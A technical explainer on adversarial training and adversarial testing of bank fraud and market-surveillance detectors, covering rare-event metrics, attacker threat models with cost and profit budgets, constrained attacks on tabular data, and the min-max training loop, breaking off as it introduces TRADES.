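# Adversarial training of fraud and market-manipulation detectors, and whether regulators require it

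## Fraud detectors, market surveillance and attackers who adapt

Banks, payment firms and exchanges use machine-learning models called detectors to score transactions, accounts and trading patterns for signs of possible fraud or manipulation. Fraudsters and manipulators have an incentive to learn which attempts succeed and change their methods, so a detector that performed well on past fraud can perform badly on new fraud. Adversarial training is one response. Engineers alter records of known fraud until the detector passes them as legitimate, then train the detector on the altered records, labelled as fraud. The technique was developed in image recognition, and its use in finance raises the questions of whether it works there and whether the law requires it.

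Payment fraud across the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for the European Union's banks. Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion of the total.

### One card payment, from request to decision

A card payment starts as a few raw fields: a merchant identifier, a card identifier, an amount, a date and a time. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes how the payment is then checked, based on the system used by the payment processor Worldline. The card issuer's server first checks the PIN, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Rules written by investigators then block requests that look plainly fraudulent, such as an internet purchase from an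 unsecured website. Both steps take milliseconds and use almost no information beyond the request itself.

If the payment passes them, the system computes derived features that compare it with the cardholder's past behaviour, such as average weekly spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last purchase. These features provide much of the useful information. A €400 purchase at an electronics shop looks ordinary unless the system also knows that the cardholder usually spends €30 and paid in another country an hour earlier. The detector turns the raw and derived features into a score, usually an estimated probability of fraud. Banks often use gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Investigators open the highest-scoring alerts, telephone the cardholders and record each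 payment as genuine or fraudulent.

In Worldline's design, the detector runs after authorisation. As the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains, this near-real-time step can block the card to prevent further fraud, but the first payment has already gone through. Other systems score the payment before letting it proceed. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) profile one that uses 87 features, including spending over the past hour, day and week, and must complete the whole computation within 200 milliseconds. They call the system representative but name no bank, so the profile is only an illustration.

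*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes the usual way to turn scores into decisions, which uses two thresholds. The system approves payments that score at or below the lower threshold, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Automatic approval can let fraud through and automatic blocking can stop honest customers, and an institution can tolerate different amounts of each error. Widening the band between the thresholds reduces both errors but uses more of analysts' time, which is the scarcest resource in the process.

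### The arithmetic of rare events

Four measures recur in this subject. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), calculated at the institution's chosen threshold.

Suppose 1,000,000 payments include 2,000 frauds, and the detector has 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 1,600 frauds but also flags 4,990 of the 998,000 legitimate payments. Precision is 1,600 out of 6,590, or 24%, so about three in four alerts are for legitimate payments. In general, if π is the share of frauds, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, precision equals πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator far exceeds the first.

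If fraudsters adapt until recall falls to 40%, the number of frauds caught drops to 800. Honest customers have not changed, so the 4,990 false alarms remain, and precision drops to about 14%.

| Frauds per 1,000,000 payments | Recall | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, before adaptation | 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 4,990 | 24% | 0.37 |
| 2,000, after adaptation | 40% | 800 | 1,200 | 4,990 | 14% | 0.21 |
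| 150, before adaptation | 80% | 120 | 30 | 4,999 | 2.3% | 0.05 |
| 150, after adaptation | 40% | 60 | 90 | 4,999 | 1.2% | 0.02 |

The lower half of the table is more realistic. According to the EBA and ECB, fraud made up between 0.014% and 0.016% of card payments by number in each half-year from 2022 to 2024 (by value, 0.033% in 2024). The 0.2% in the worked example is roughly thirteen times the rate by number. At the European rate, a detector with 80% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04% to get back to 24% precision.

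Accuracy, the share of all payments that a detector classifies correctly, barely reflects this. In the worked example, it falls from 99.46% to 99.38% while the number of missed frauds triples. A system that approved every payment would score 99.8%. The length of the alert queue is also a poor guide. It falls from 6,590 to 5,790, which a manager who watched only the workload might mistake for an improvement.

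*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial detectors, relies mainly on PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of frauds in the data. Because that baseline varies, results are hard to compare across datasets. Frauds make up 0.17% of the records in one public card dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.6% in a simulated one and 3.5% in a set of online payments. All three shares exceed the European card rate, so precision measured on any of these datasets will tend to overstate the precision a detector would achieve at a bank. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count how many frauds appear among the limited number of alerts that investigators can check, which is closer to how detectors are used in practice.

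### Late labels and changing behaviour

A fraud detector learns from payments labelled as fraudulent or genuine, and labelling takes time. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com (2021), reports that internal investigations take minutes to days, while notices from outside, such as those from card issuers, take days to weeks. Most payments are never checked. Worldline's system treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a certain time, such as a month, so fraud that no cardholder noticed enters the training data labelled as genuine.

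The detector's own decisions distort the record further, because when it blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. A firm can correct for this by always letting a small random share of payments through, but as Tax and colleagues point out, it then loses money to fraud it could have stopped.

Deng proves that no calculation from an institution's records can guarantee today's error rate unless the institution also assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. Payments approved today have outcomes that are still unknown, and everything on file, including scores, past audits and matured labels, is equally consistent with none of those payments being fraudulent and with all of them being fraudulent. Assuming such a limit is fairly safe when the customer population is stable, but much less so when an adaptive attacker changes behaviour in response to what the detector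 catches.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, replayed nine weeks of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, releasing each label only after a lag of two weekly cycles. In the eighth week, confirmed frauds jumped from 90 to 235, and 206 of them belonged to one coordinated burst of low-value payments. A tree-based detector with periodic retraining caught only 9.2 percentage points more of the burst than the same detector left untouched, and both missed much of it because the latest version of each predated the new pattern. Without any labelled examples of the attack, an agent built on a language model, which compared every payment with the user's recent history, caught 38.4 points more than the untouched detector. Tan and colleagues were testing their own design and report differences instead of absolute recall. Still, one would expect retraining to help little when the relevant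 labels arrive after the attack is over.

It is harder to say whether the people behind that burst were reacting to Coinbase's detector or had found something new to try. Data changes over time for many reasons, and any such change is called drift. Tax and colleagues separate three kinds. Genuine customers shop differently at Christmas or in a pandemic. The firm's own systems change, as when a better login check alters the mix of people who reach the payment page. And fraudsters modify an attack until it gets through, which is adversarial drift. A change to the website usually shows up all at once, but adversarial drift tends to be gradual, because fraudsters do more of what works and less of what fails. It can also recur, because they sometimes retry an old method to find out whether it still fails.

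If customers' habits have changed, retraining on recent data largely solves the problem, but if fraudsters are responding to the detector, each retrained version gives them something new to respond to. The two kinds of change can look alike in the data, and a tool that flags anything unusual will produce a spike of false alarms whenever the firm releases a new version of its site.

Some criminals adapt by switching to kinds of fraud that the detector was not built to catch. In Britain, unauthorised fraud cases fell by 17% in the first half of 2026, while losses to scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose by 22% to £316 million, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance reported in The Paypers' *UK Finance*. The trade body says better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards manipulating people. It has an interest in saying so, since it also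 wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for prevention, and the two trends alone do not prove a cause. But the EBA (2025) reports a similar shift. It finds that strong customer authentication, the two-factor check that European law requires for many payments, still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, while manipulation of payers is growing. In such a scam the real customer may well pay from the usual device with the right password, and many of the signals that reveal a stolen card are missing.

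### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the most widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine-learning models, as voluntary guidance. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Evasion occurs after training, when an attacker alters an input so that the detector scores it as legitimate. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data or labels used to train the detector, and the damage appears later. Detectors that are retrained on recent payments are vulnerable to both. An unreported fraud recorded as genuine in the training data counts as poisoning only if someone put it there to corrupt the model, though the effect may be much the same when it is accidental.

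Evasion starts from a record x that the detector f correctly classifies as fraud. The attacker looks for an altered record x′, within a distance ε of x, that f classifies as legitimate. Researchers took this definition from image recognition, where a small ε guarantees that a person would notice no difference between the two pictures. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, that the definition transfers badly to financial tables. Changing an applicant's status from employed to unemployed alters a single field but describes a different borrower. An altered record must also be feasible, meaning it obeys the rules of real financial data. Fraudsters also control the detector's features only indirectly, through what they buy, where and how often.

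A white-box attacker has the detector's full design, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe results but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features a bank computes but not how the detector weighs them. A card fraudster is usually close to black-box, learning only whether a payment went through. White-box attacks are useful to the defender as a worst case, but they poorly predict what criminals will do. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 inputs that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

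Clean performance means a detector's results on unaltered records, and robust performance means its results on attacked ones. Studies often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked records that the detector gets wrong, or robust accuracy, the share it gets right. The two add up to 100% when they cover the same attacked records. The success rate reliably measures the damage an attack does only if the testers started with records that the detector had classified correctly. Otherwise it includes mistakes that the detector was already making.

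### Surveillance of trading

Exchanges, brokers and banks also run detectors over trading to find manipulation, which is conduct that gives other traders a false impression of supply, demand or price. A standard example is spoofing, in which a trader places orders that they intend to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Much of what holds for payments also holds here. But while a payment is a single event with a history behind it, spoofing exists only in a sequence of orders, changes, cancellations and trades, sometimes spread over several accounts or venues. Each message in the sequence may be ordinary by itself, and honest market makers, who quote prices to buy and sell all day, also cancel most of their orders.

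Market surveillance systems usually raise alerts after the activity has occurred and leave the decision to people. A compliance analyst replays the orders, looks for an innocent explanation, closes most of the alerts and refers a few for investigation. Because the offence depends on intent, confirmation may have to wait for an enforcement case that takes years. Traders misled by a spoofer seldom find out, so they rarely report it the way a cardholder reports an unfamiliar charge. As a result, there are few confirmed cases, most labels record an analyst's opinion, and nobody can measure recall reliably. Manipulation is also harder to simulate than card fraud, because other traders react to the orders and the altered sequence has to be plausible as part of a market.

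### Four practices that people confuse

Discussions of adversarial methods in finance run together several activities that share a vocabulary and little else.

In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs that make the detector fail, label them correctly and train the detector on them, often repeating the cycle as it improves. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the most promising defences against evasion but warn that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Alternatives include clipping extreme input values and averaging the scores of several different models, both of which Zeng and colleagues compare with adversarial training.

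Adversarial testing measures how well a finished detector handles inputs altered to fool it, regardless of how the detector was trained. A bank can therefore test a model it bought from a vendor, and it can include the test in model validation, its independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. The usefulness of the test depends on the quality of the attack. Researchers have repeatedly announced defences that withstood familiar attacks and then failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

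Synthetic data from generative adversarial networks is grouped with adversarial training mostly because of its name. In such a network, one model generates artificial records and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, until the artificial records look convincing. Banks can use these records to add examples of fraud to a training set that has too few. The adversary is the second model, and the goal is to produce records that resemble fraud the bank already has on file. Unless someone also steers the records towards the detector's errors, they reveal little about what a fraudster would try next.

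General cybersecurity controls protect the computers, accounts and data a detector depends on. Access restrictions and logs can make poisoning harder and keep a model's parameters secret, but they don't stop a fraudster who submits an ordinary payment through the usual channel. NIST's taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on the underlying systems, which the cybersecurity literature covers.

Whether regulators require adversarial training depends on the duty a legal text describes. A bank could satisfy a duty to test its detector against manipulation without using adversarial training, and it could satisfy a duty to secure its systems without doing either. A duty to keep a model accurate as conditions change might lead a bank to use adversarial training, or only to retrain more often.

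## Specifying what an attacker can change and what it costs

Before developers can train a detector on altered records, they have to decide which alterations count as attacks. They set this out in a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much. The threat model determines which records the training procedure generates, so a poor one can produce a detector that is robust only against unrealistic attacks.

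For financial records the specification has three parts: the rules that every valid record obeys, a list of the features the attacker can change, and a limit on the total change. An altered record x′ counts as an attack on a known fraud x if it meets all three conditions:

- x′ is valid
- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i with mᵢ = 0
- c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here mᵢ is 1 if the attacker can change feature i and 0 otherwise, c measures the size or cost of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget. Adversarial training searches this set for the records the detector gets most badly wrong.

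### Why "every feature may move a little" fails

In image recognition, the third condition is almost the only limit on the attacker. Each pixel may change by at most ε (max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε). Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* that the only other rule is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. All pixels are measured in the same unit, so a single small ε can keep every change imperceptible.

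*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) argues that the limit on an attacker's changes should depend on what they cost the attacker, since that decides whether anyone will make them. The paper's example is a fraudulent payment of $200 sent from an Android phone. Nobody can say whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. Imperceptibility hardly matters either, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded, however little it resembles the original.

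*CaFA* (2025) measures standardised distance so that a feature running into the thousands does not swamp one that runs from 0 to 10. But two features with the same spread can take very different amounts of effort to change, and the effort can depend on direction, while an ordinary distance is the same both ways. In its cost model for bank-account applications, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) prices a switch from a paid email address to a free one at $0.10 and the reverse at $10.

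### Validity rules and how projection repairs a record

The simplest validity rules cover one field at a time. For example, an amount must be positive, and an age must be a whole number in a plausible range. Software can enforce these rules by clipping a value to its range or rounding it.

Categories need more care because engineers usually turn each one into several columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). With three card types, a Visa card might be (1, 0, 0). An attack that adjusts each column separately can produce (0.6, 0.4, 0), a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0 restores a single card type.

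Other rules link several fields. A borrower's open accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts, and total debt must equal the sum of its parts. The loan data used by Zeng and colleagues contain a stricter link, because the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n together fix the instalment:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01³⁶ / (1.01³⁶ − 1), or 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 and changes nothing else, the instalment no longer matches the amount, rate and term. A basic data check would reject the record before the detector scored it.

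| Record | Amount | Months | Instalment | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 36 | 332.14 | Yes |
| Amount changed alone | 9,000 | 36 | 332.14 | No, the formula gives 298.93 |
| Same record after projection | 9,000 | 36 | 298.93 | Yes |
| Term changed instead, after projection | 10,000 | 60 | 222.44 | Yes |

Projection means moving an invalid record back into the set of valid ones, strictly to the nearest valid record. Zeng and colleagues use a simpler repair that keeps the altered amount, rate and term and replaces the instalment with the value they imply. They apply it after every step of the attack, so each new step starts from a valid record. Running the attack without repairs and discarding invalid records at the end can make a detector look much safer than it is, because most of the discarded records could have been repaired.

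When a rule has no convenient repair formula, Simonetto and colleagues turn it into a penalty that is zero if the record satisfies the rule. The rule a = b becomes |a − b|, and a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b). The unrepaired loan above has a penalty of 33.21, and a record listing nine open accounts but only seven accounts in total has a penalty of 2. The attack then searches for changes that both fool the detector and bring the sum of the penalties to zero.

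An altered record can pass every one of these checks and still carry the wrong label. A payment with a stolen card is fraud whatever phone it comes from. The loan data, however, record whether borrowers defaulted, and someone who borrows 9,000 instead of 10,000 has less to repay and might not default. If developers keep the label "default" on the altered record, they may be training the model on a wrong label. Developers therefore have to check whether each permitted change only hides what happened or could change the outcome itself.

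### The mutability mask

The mutability mask m is a list with one value for each feature. At each step the attack proposes a set of changes Δ, and the software multiplies them by the mask feature by feature, Δ ← m ⊙ Δ, which sets changes to frozen features to zero. In the loan data, Zeng and colleagues treat the amount, income, purpose and term as stated by the borrower, so the attack can change them. They freeze credit-bureau records and the platform's internal features. They define the mask on the original fields and then apply it to the encoded columns, so that the columns for a categorical field are either all free or all frozen.

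An attacker can change some fields indirectly. Borrowers do not enter the instalment themselves, but it changes when they ask for a smaller loan. Most derived features in a payment system, such as average weekly spending, can be changed in the same way. A mask that freezes everything the bank computes therefore understates what an attacker can do, unless the software recalculates the derived features after each change.

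Fraudsters can't backdate an account, but they can get around this by buying an old one. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites market prices of about $42 for a six-month-old account and $21 for a new one. A list of ones and zeros that marks each feature as changeable or frozen can't include these prices.

### Limits in distance, money and profit

A distance budget is the easiest limit to set because it requires no knowledge of fraud. Developers can cap the largest change to any feature, the sum of all changes or the number of features changed. Such budgets remain common. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), for example, tests credit-scoring and fraud models against small perturbations. However, developers have no business basis for choosing the size of the budget, ε, and their choice affects how robust a model appears.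 In *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a larger maximum distance lowered robust accuracy in 16 of 20 cases.

Distance limits also work poorly for categories. Zeng and colleagues cap the change to each encoded column at 0.1. The column holding the 1 therefore cannot fall below 0.9, and no other can rise above 0.1, so the one-hot repair always restores the original category. Under their formulas, the attacker can adjust an amount but cannot switch card type, although a real fraudster could do so by using a different card. Zeng and colleagues call the budget a first stress test and recommend adding monetary budgets.

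A cost budget replaces distance with falsification cost. Each feature has its own cost function, and the total is the sum:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε, with ε in dollars

For a categorical feature, the cost function is a table listing the cost of changing each value to another. Keeping the same value costs nothing, and an impossible change has infinite cost, which rules it out just as a zero in the mask does. For a public dataset of online payments, Kireev and colleagues (2022) assume that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the type of payment card $20, for a total of $20.30 if all three change. They base the card figure on the price of obtaining another card.

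A fixed budget still treats every fraud alike, although a criminal will spend more to push through a large payment than a small one. The utility budget deals with this by subtracting the cost from the gain g, here the value of the payment, and requiring a minimum profit τ:

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the changes don't affect the gain, this is the same as giving each record its own cost budget of g(x) − τ. The table compares two fixed budgets with a rule that the attacker must at least break even (τ = 0), using the prices above.

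| Altered record | Cost | Profit | Within a $10 budget? | Within a $30 budget? | Breaks even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 payment, new device and email | $0.30 | $14.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $15 payment, new card type as well | $20.30 | −$5.30 | No | Yes | No |
| $2,000 payment, new device and email | $0.30 | $1,999.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $2,000 payment, new card type as well | $20.30 | $1,979.70 | No | Yes | Yes |

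Only the profit rule classifies all four cases correctly. The $10 budget leaves out a highly profitable attack on the large payment. The $30 budget includes that attack, but also trains the detector against an attack on the small payment that would lose the attacker money.

If fraudsters make a payment smaller to avoid attention, their gain also shrinks, so the formula needs no extra term for the lost profit. Kireev and colleagues also suggest reducing the gain to account for the risk of being caught. If later checks recover one payment in four, the gain to use for a $2,000 payment is about $1,500, its average value to the attacker.

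The case for limiting attackers by profit rather than cost is good but rests on few experiments. In the 2022 tests, detectors trained with a profit limit (a utility budget) held up reasonably well against attackers with a fixed budget, but detectors trained with a fixed budget often failed against profit-seeking attackers. On home-loan data, some of those fixed-budget detectors let profit-seeking attackers earn more than a detector without adversarial training did. Kireev and colleagues therefore prefer the utility budget when the attacker's aims are unknown. However, they kept the validity rules simple by avoiding features that depend on one another. Zeng and colleagues used detailed rules but no prices, and a bank would need both.

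Combining them is difficult because the order of operations matters. Zeng and colleagues apply the mask, add the change, enforce the distance limit and then repair the record. Because the repair comes last, an overwritten instalment can end up further from its original value than ε allows. Kireev and colleagues (2023) alternate between correcting the categories and correcting the cost until both conditions hold, though during training they accept fractional categories as an approximation.

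### Who can supply the costs

No one person in a bank is likely to know everything an attacker can change and what each change costs. Data engineers know which fields come from the customer and which the bank computes. Lending staff know the contractual formulas. Investigators have seen what fraudsters changed in confirmed cases, and analysts who follow criminal marketplaces can put prices on stolen cards and accounts. The people building the detector have to collect this information and write it down in a form that others can challenge.

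Exact prices are hard to get, and reasonable guesses can differ widely. For home loans, Kireev and colleagues (2022) assumed that raising a stated income by $1 costs the applicant $1, mainly to illustrate the method. For applications to open bank accounts, Kireev and colleagues (2023) put the total cost of changing income at about $10, the price of a false payslip. Raising a stated income by $20,000 would therefore cost $20,000 under the first assumption and about $10 under the second. The defender only needs an estimate that is not too high, because a detector that withstands an attacker who pays $10 will also withstand one who has to pay more.

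Experts can often rank costs even when they cannot put a number on them. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) asks experts to label the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. They consider the money involved, whether the change would spoil the attack, and whether it would look suspicious. Each label is converted to a percentage of the feature's maximum value, and the attacker may move feature j anywhere in the range [xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ]. This method is quick to set up, but it sets no limit on total cost, so an attacker can change every feature by the full amount allowed at once.

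Changes can also be scored by the time they take. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns one unit to a change that the operator of a fake website can make within a day and four to one that takes weeks. It then calculates the lowest total score needed to evade detection for each of 300 phishing sites. The median was two units for all four types of model tested, and randomly varying every score by up to 20% did not change it. Doubling the scores of the low-scoring features doubled the median, but the same three features were still altered most often. This supports using ranked scores to find weak points, though a profit limit still needs actual costs in money to compare with the gain.

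Allagan and colleagues conclude that no choice of model can raise the attacker's minimum cost above that of the cheapest available change. Their proof assumes that a given share of sites can evade the detector with one such change, but that share depends on the detector. All four models had ordinary training, so the experiment does not show how far adversarial training could reduce that share.

### Too narrow or too generous

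When the specification is too narrow, the detector scores well in testing because training and testing share the same assumptions, but the attacker then does something those assumptions exclude. In Kireev and colleagues' 2022 experiments, attackers with a $1,000 budget made large profits against a detector trained for a $10 budget. Treating a feature as fixed when criminals can buy it causes the same problem, and developers will not see it in their test results.

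Without validity rules, the training data can be full of invalid records, such as half-Visa cards and impossible instalments. The detector can then learn to spot those faults, which no real fraudster's record will contain.

A bank loses customers if its specification lets the attacker change too much. The more freely an imagined fraudster can change a record, the more the altered frauds look like ordinary payments, and a detector trained to flag them will flag honest people too. Chen and colleagues found that wider ranges generally raised the false-positive rate without necessarily making the detector harder to evade. If the ranges are wide enough, the developers might as well delete every feature the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues use a detector without those features as a benchmark. On the online payments data it reached 68.5% accuracy, against 75.5% for the full model, and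 it was immune to any attack within the specification. An adversarially trained detector is not worth having if it is less accurate than this benchmark, and theirs was less accurate when the budget was set at $30.

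## Training neural networks and decision trees on worst-case records

Once developers have decided which altered records count as attacks, they train the detector on the ones it scores most wrongly. Ordinary training chooses the detector's parameters, θ, to make the average loss over past payments as small as possible. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the score for record x is from its label y. For a fraud with score p, the usual loss is −ln p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows quickly as p falls. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each record instead:

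min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

A(x) is the set of altered records that are valid, respect the mutability mask and stay within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put adversarial training for image recognition in this min-max form. The attacker looks for the alteration that maximizes the detector's loss, and the developer trains the detector to minimize that maximum. If the maximum loss for a given fraud is small enough, no permitted alteration of that fraud gets past the detector. This holds only for changes the threat model includes, and only if the search found the worst one.

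### The training loop for a neural network

In a neural network, software can calculate how the loss responds to a small change in any weight or any input. These rates of change form the gradient. Ordinary training uses the gradient for the weights, and the attack uses the gradient for the record's features. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled payments.
2. For each fraud in the batch, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to its features, and apply the mask so that frozen features stay put.
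3. Move every other feature a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss. If the record now exceeds the budget or breaks a validity rule, project it back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
5. Calculate the loss on the altered frauds and the legitimate payments, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
6. Start again with the next batch and the new weights.

In symbols, each attack step is

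x′ ← Π( x′ + α · m ⊙ sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the features, m is the mask and Π is the projection. Developers cannot generate the altered frauds once and keep reusing them, because the worst alteration depends on the current weights.

Step 5 treats each altered record as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neural networks don't quite meet those conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still steadily reduced the worst-case loss. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar final losses, which suggests that one run usually comes close to the worst case.

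That evidence comes from pictures of digits and everyday objects. Financial records are harder to search because they contain categories and linked fields, so a small change may make a record invalid and only a larger one may be allowed. Simonetto and colleagues therefore combine gradient steps with an evolutionary search, which tries many combinations of changes and keeps the promising ones.

### A detector with two features

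The simplest case is a logistic detector, which adds a bias to the weighted sum of a record's features and converts the total z into a score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the bias is −2 and a known fraud has features (1.5, 0.5). Then z = 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, and the score is 0.818.

Now suppose the attacker can lower the first feature by up to 0.5 and cannot change the second. Lowering either feature would raise the loss, but the mask allows changes only to the first. With steps of 0.25, the attack moves the first feature to 1.25 and then to 1.0. A third step would take it to 0.75, so the projection returns it to 1.0. The score is now 0.622, and a bank that blocks payments scoring above 0.7 would let this one through.

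| | Original fraud (1.5, 0.5) | Altered fraud (1.0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum z | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.818 | 0.622 |
| Loss | 0.201 | 0.474 |
| Gradient for the first weight | −0.274 | −0.378 |
| Gradient for the second weight | −0.091 | −0.189 |
| Gradient for the bias | −0.182 | −0.378 |

For a fraud, the gradient for each weight is (score − 1) times the feature's value. Training subtracts this negative gradient, so all the parameters rise. The first weight rises three times as much as the second in an ordinary step, which uses the original record, and twice as much in an adversarial step, which uses the altered record. With a learning rate of 1, the ordinary step gives weights of (2.274, 1.091) and the adversarial step gives (2.378, 1.189). The ordinary step lowers the ratio of the second weight to the first from 0.5 to 0.48, while the adversarial step leaves it at 0.5.

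So on this record alone, adversarial training only prevents a shift towards the feature that the attacker controls. Legitimate payments in the batch move the ratio further. Adding one at (1, 0) raises the ratio to 0.615 after an ordinary step and 0.633 after an adversarial one. The difference can grow over many steps, because the altered frauds are 0.5 closer to legitimate payments on the first feature and no closer on the second.

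For a linear detector, the worst case also has an exact formula. The attack reduces z by 0.5 × |w₁|, where w₁ is the first weight. Adversarial training therefore penalises a large first weight but not a large second one.

The bias rises twice as fast on the altered record as on the original, and a higher bias raises the score of every payment, including honest ones. Unless developers also adjust the decision threshold, the detector will block more payments from honest customers.

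The method also needs another informative feature to rely on. In the phishing experiments by Allagan and colleagues, one version of the detector used mostly features of a site's infrastructure, which are hard to change, but kept the state of the site's security certificate. When the certificate could be improved, the median cost of evasion was still only one to two units. Adversarial training would face the same difficulty, since it can only shift weight to hard-to-change features that carry enough information.

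### Choosing the budget, the steps and the class weights

Researchers who compare training methods often need a distance budget that is equally demanding on every dataset. To find one, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, train an ordinary model and search for the distance at which attacks reduce its accuracy by about a tenth. This procedure is repeatable and avoids setting the budget arbitrarily. However, the resulting budget reflects how fragile the model is, so a bank would still have to check whether criminals can make changes of that size.

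The number of steps determines how thorough the attack is. With only three steps of 0.1, the attack on the logistic detector would reach just 1.2 on the first feature, and the developer would record a loss of 0.341 when the true worst case is 0.474. A single large step takes the least computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets a network can learn to recognise the few patterns such attacks produce and still fail against attacks with many steps. They used 40 steps for digits and seven for photographs, and Zeng and colleagues use ten for financial records.

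Each extra step requires another pass through the network, so ten steps take roughly eleven times the computation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Some variants reduce the computation by using a single gradient calculation to update both the weights and the altered records. *DeepTrust* (2025), on detecting malicious Android apps, adapts one of these variants to features that can only be 0 or 1, as encoded categories are.

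Small networks may be unable to learn from adversarial training. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned well with ordinary training. Because fraud is rare, a detector that failed this way might approve every payment and still have excellent accuracy, so developers have to watch recall and precision during training.

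Fraud is so rare that a random batch may contain few or no frauds to alter in step 1. A batch of 512 payments contains about one fraud if the fraud rate is 0.2%. At the European card rate of about 0.015%, only about one batch in 13 contains any. Developers can sample frauds more often than they occur or, as Zeng and colleagues do, multiply the loss on frauds by a class weight. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a weight of 499 gives the two classes equal influence.

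Altering frauds also changes how much they influence training. In the logistic example, the alteration more than doubled the loss on the fraud, much as a higher class weight would. A class weight chosen for ordinary training may therefore be too high for adversarial training, so developers should tune the weight together with the adversarial training and then set the threshold on unaltered data.

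In image recognition, the attack usually alters every training example, because misclassifying any class counts as a mistake. For payments, it makes more sense to alter only the fraudulent records. Honest cardholders do not try to make their payments look fraudulent, and training the detector as if they did would reduce its ability to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

Developers must also choose which attack algorithm to train on. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which used Lending Club loans, robustness improved most when the test attack was of the same type as the training attack. Training on randomly corrupted records helped less, and its benefits carried over less to other attacks. Training on a mix of attack types worked better when the test attacks varied, which is closer to what a lender would face.

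### TRADES: setting a price on robustness

The min-max objective gives developers no direct control over how much clean performance they give up. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called TRADES to provide it. They start by splitting the robust error, the share of records that are wrong under attack, into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

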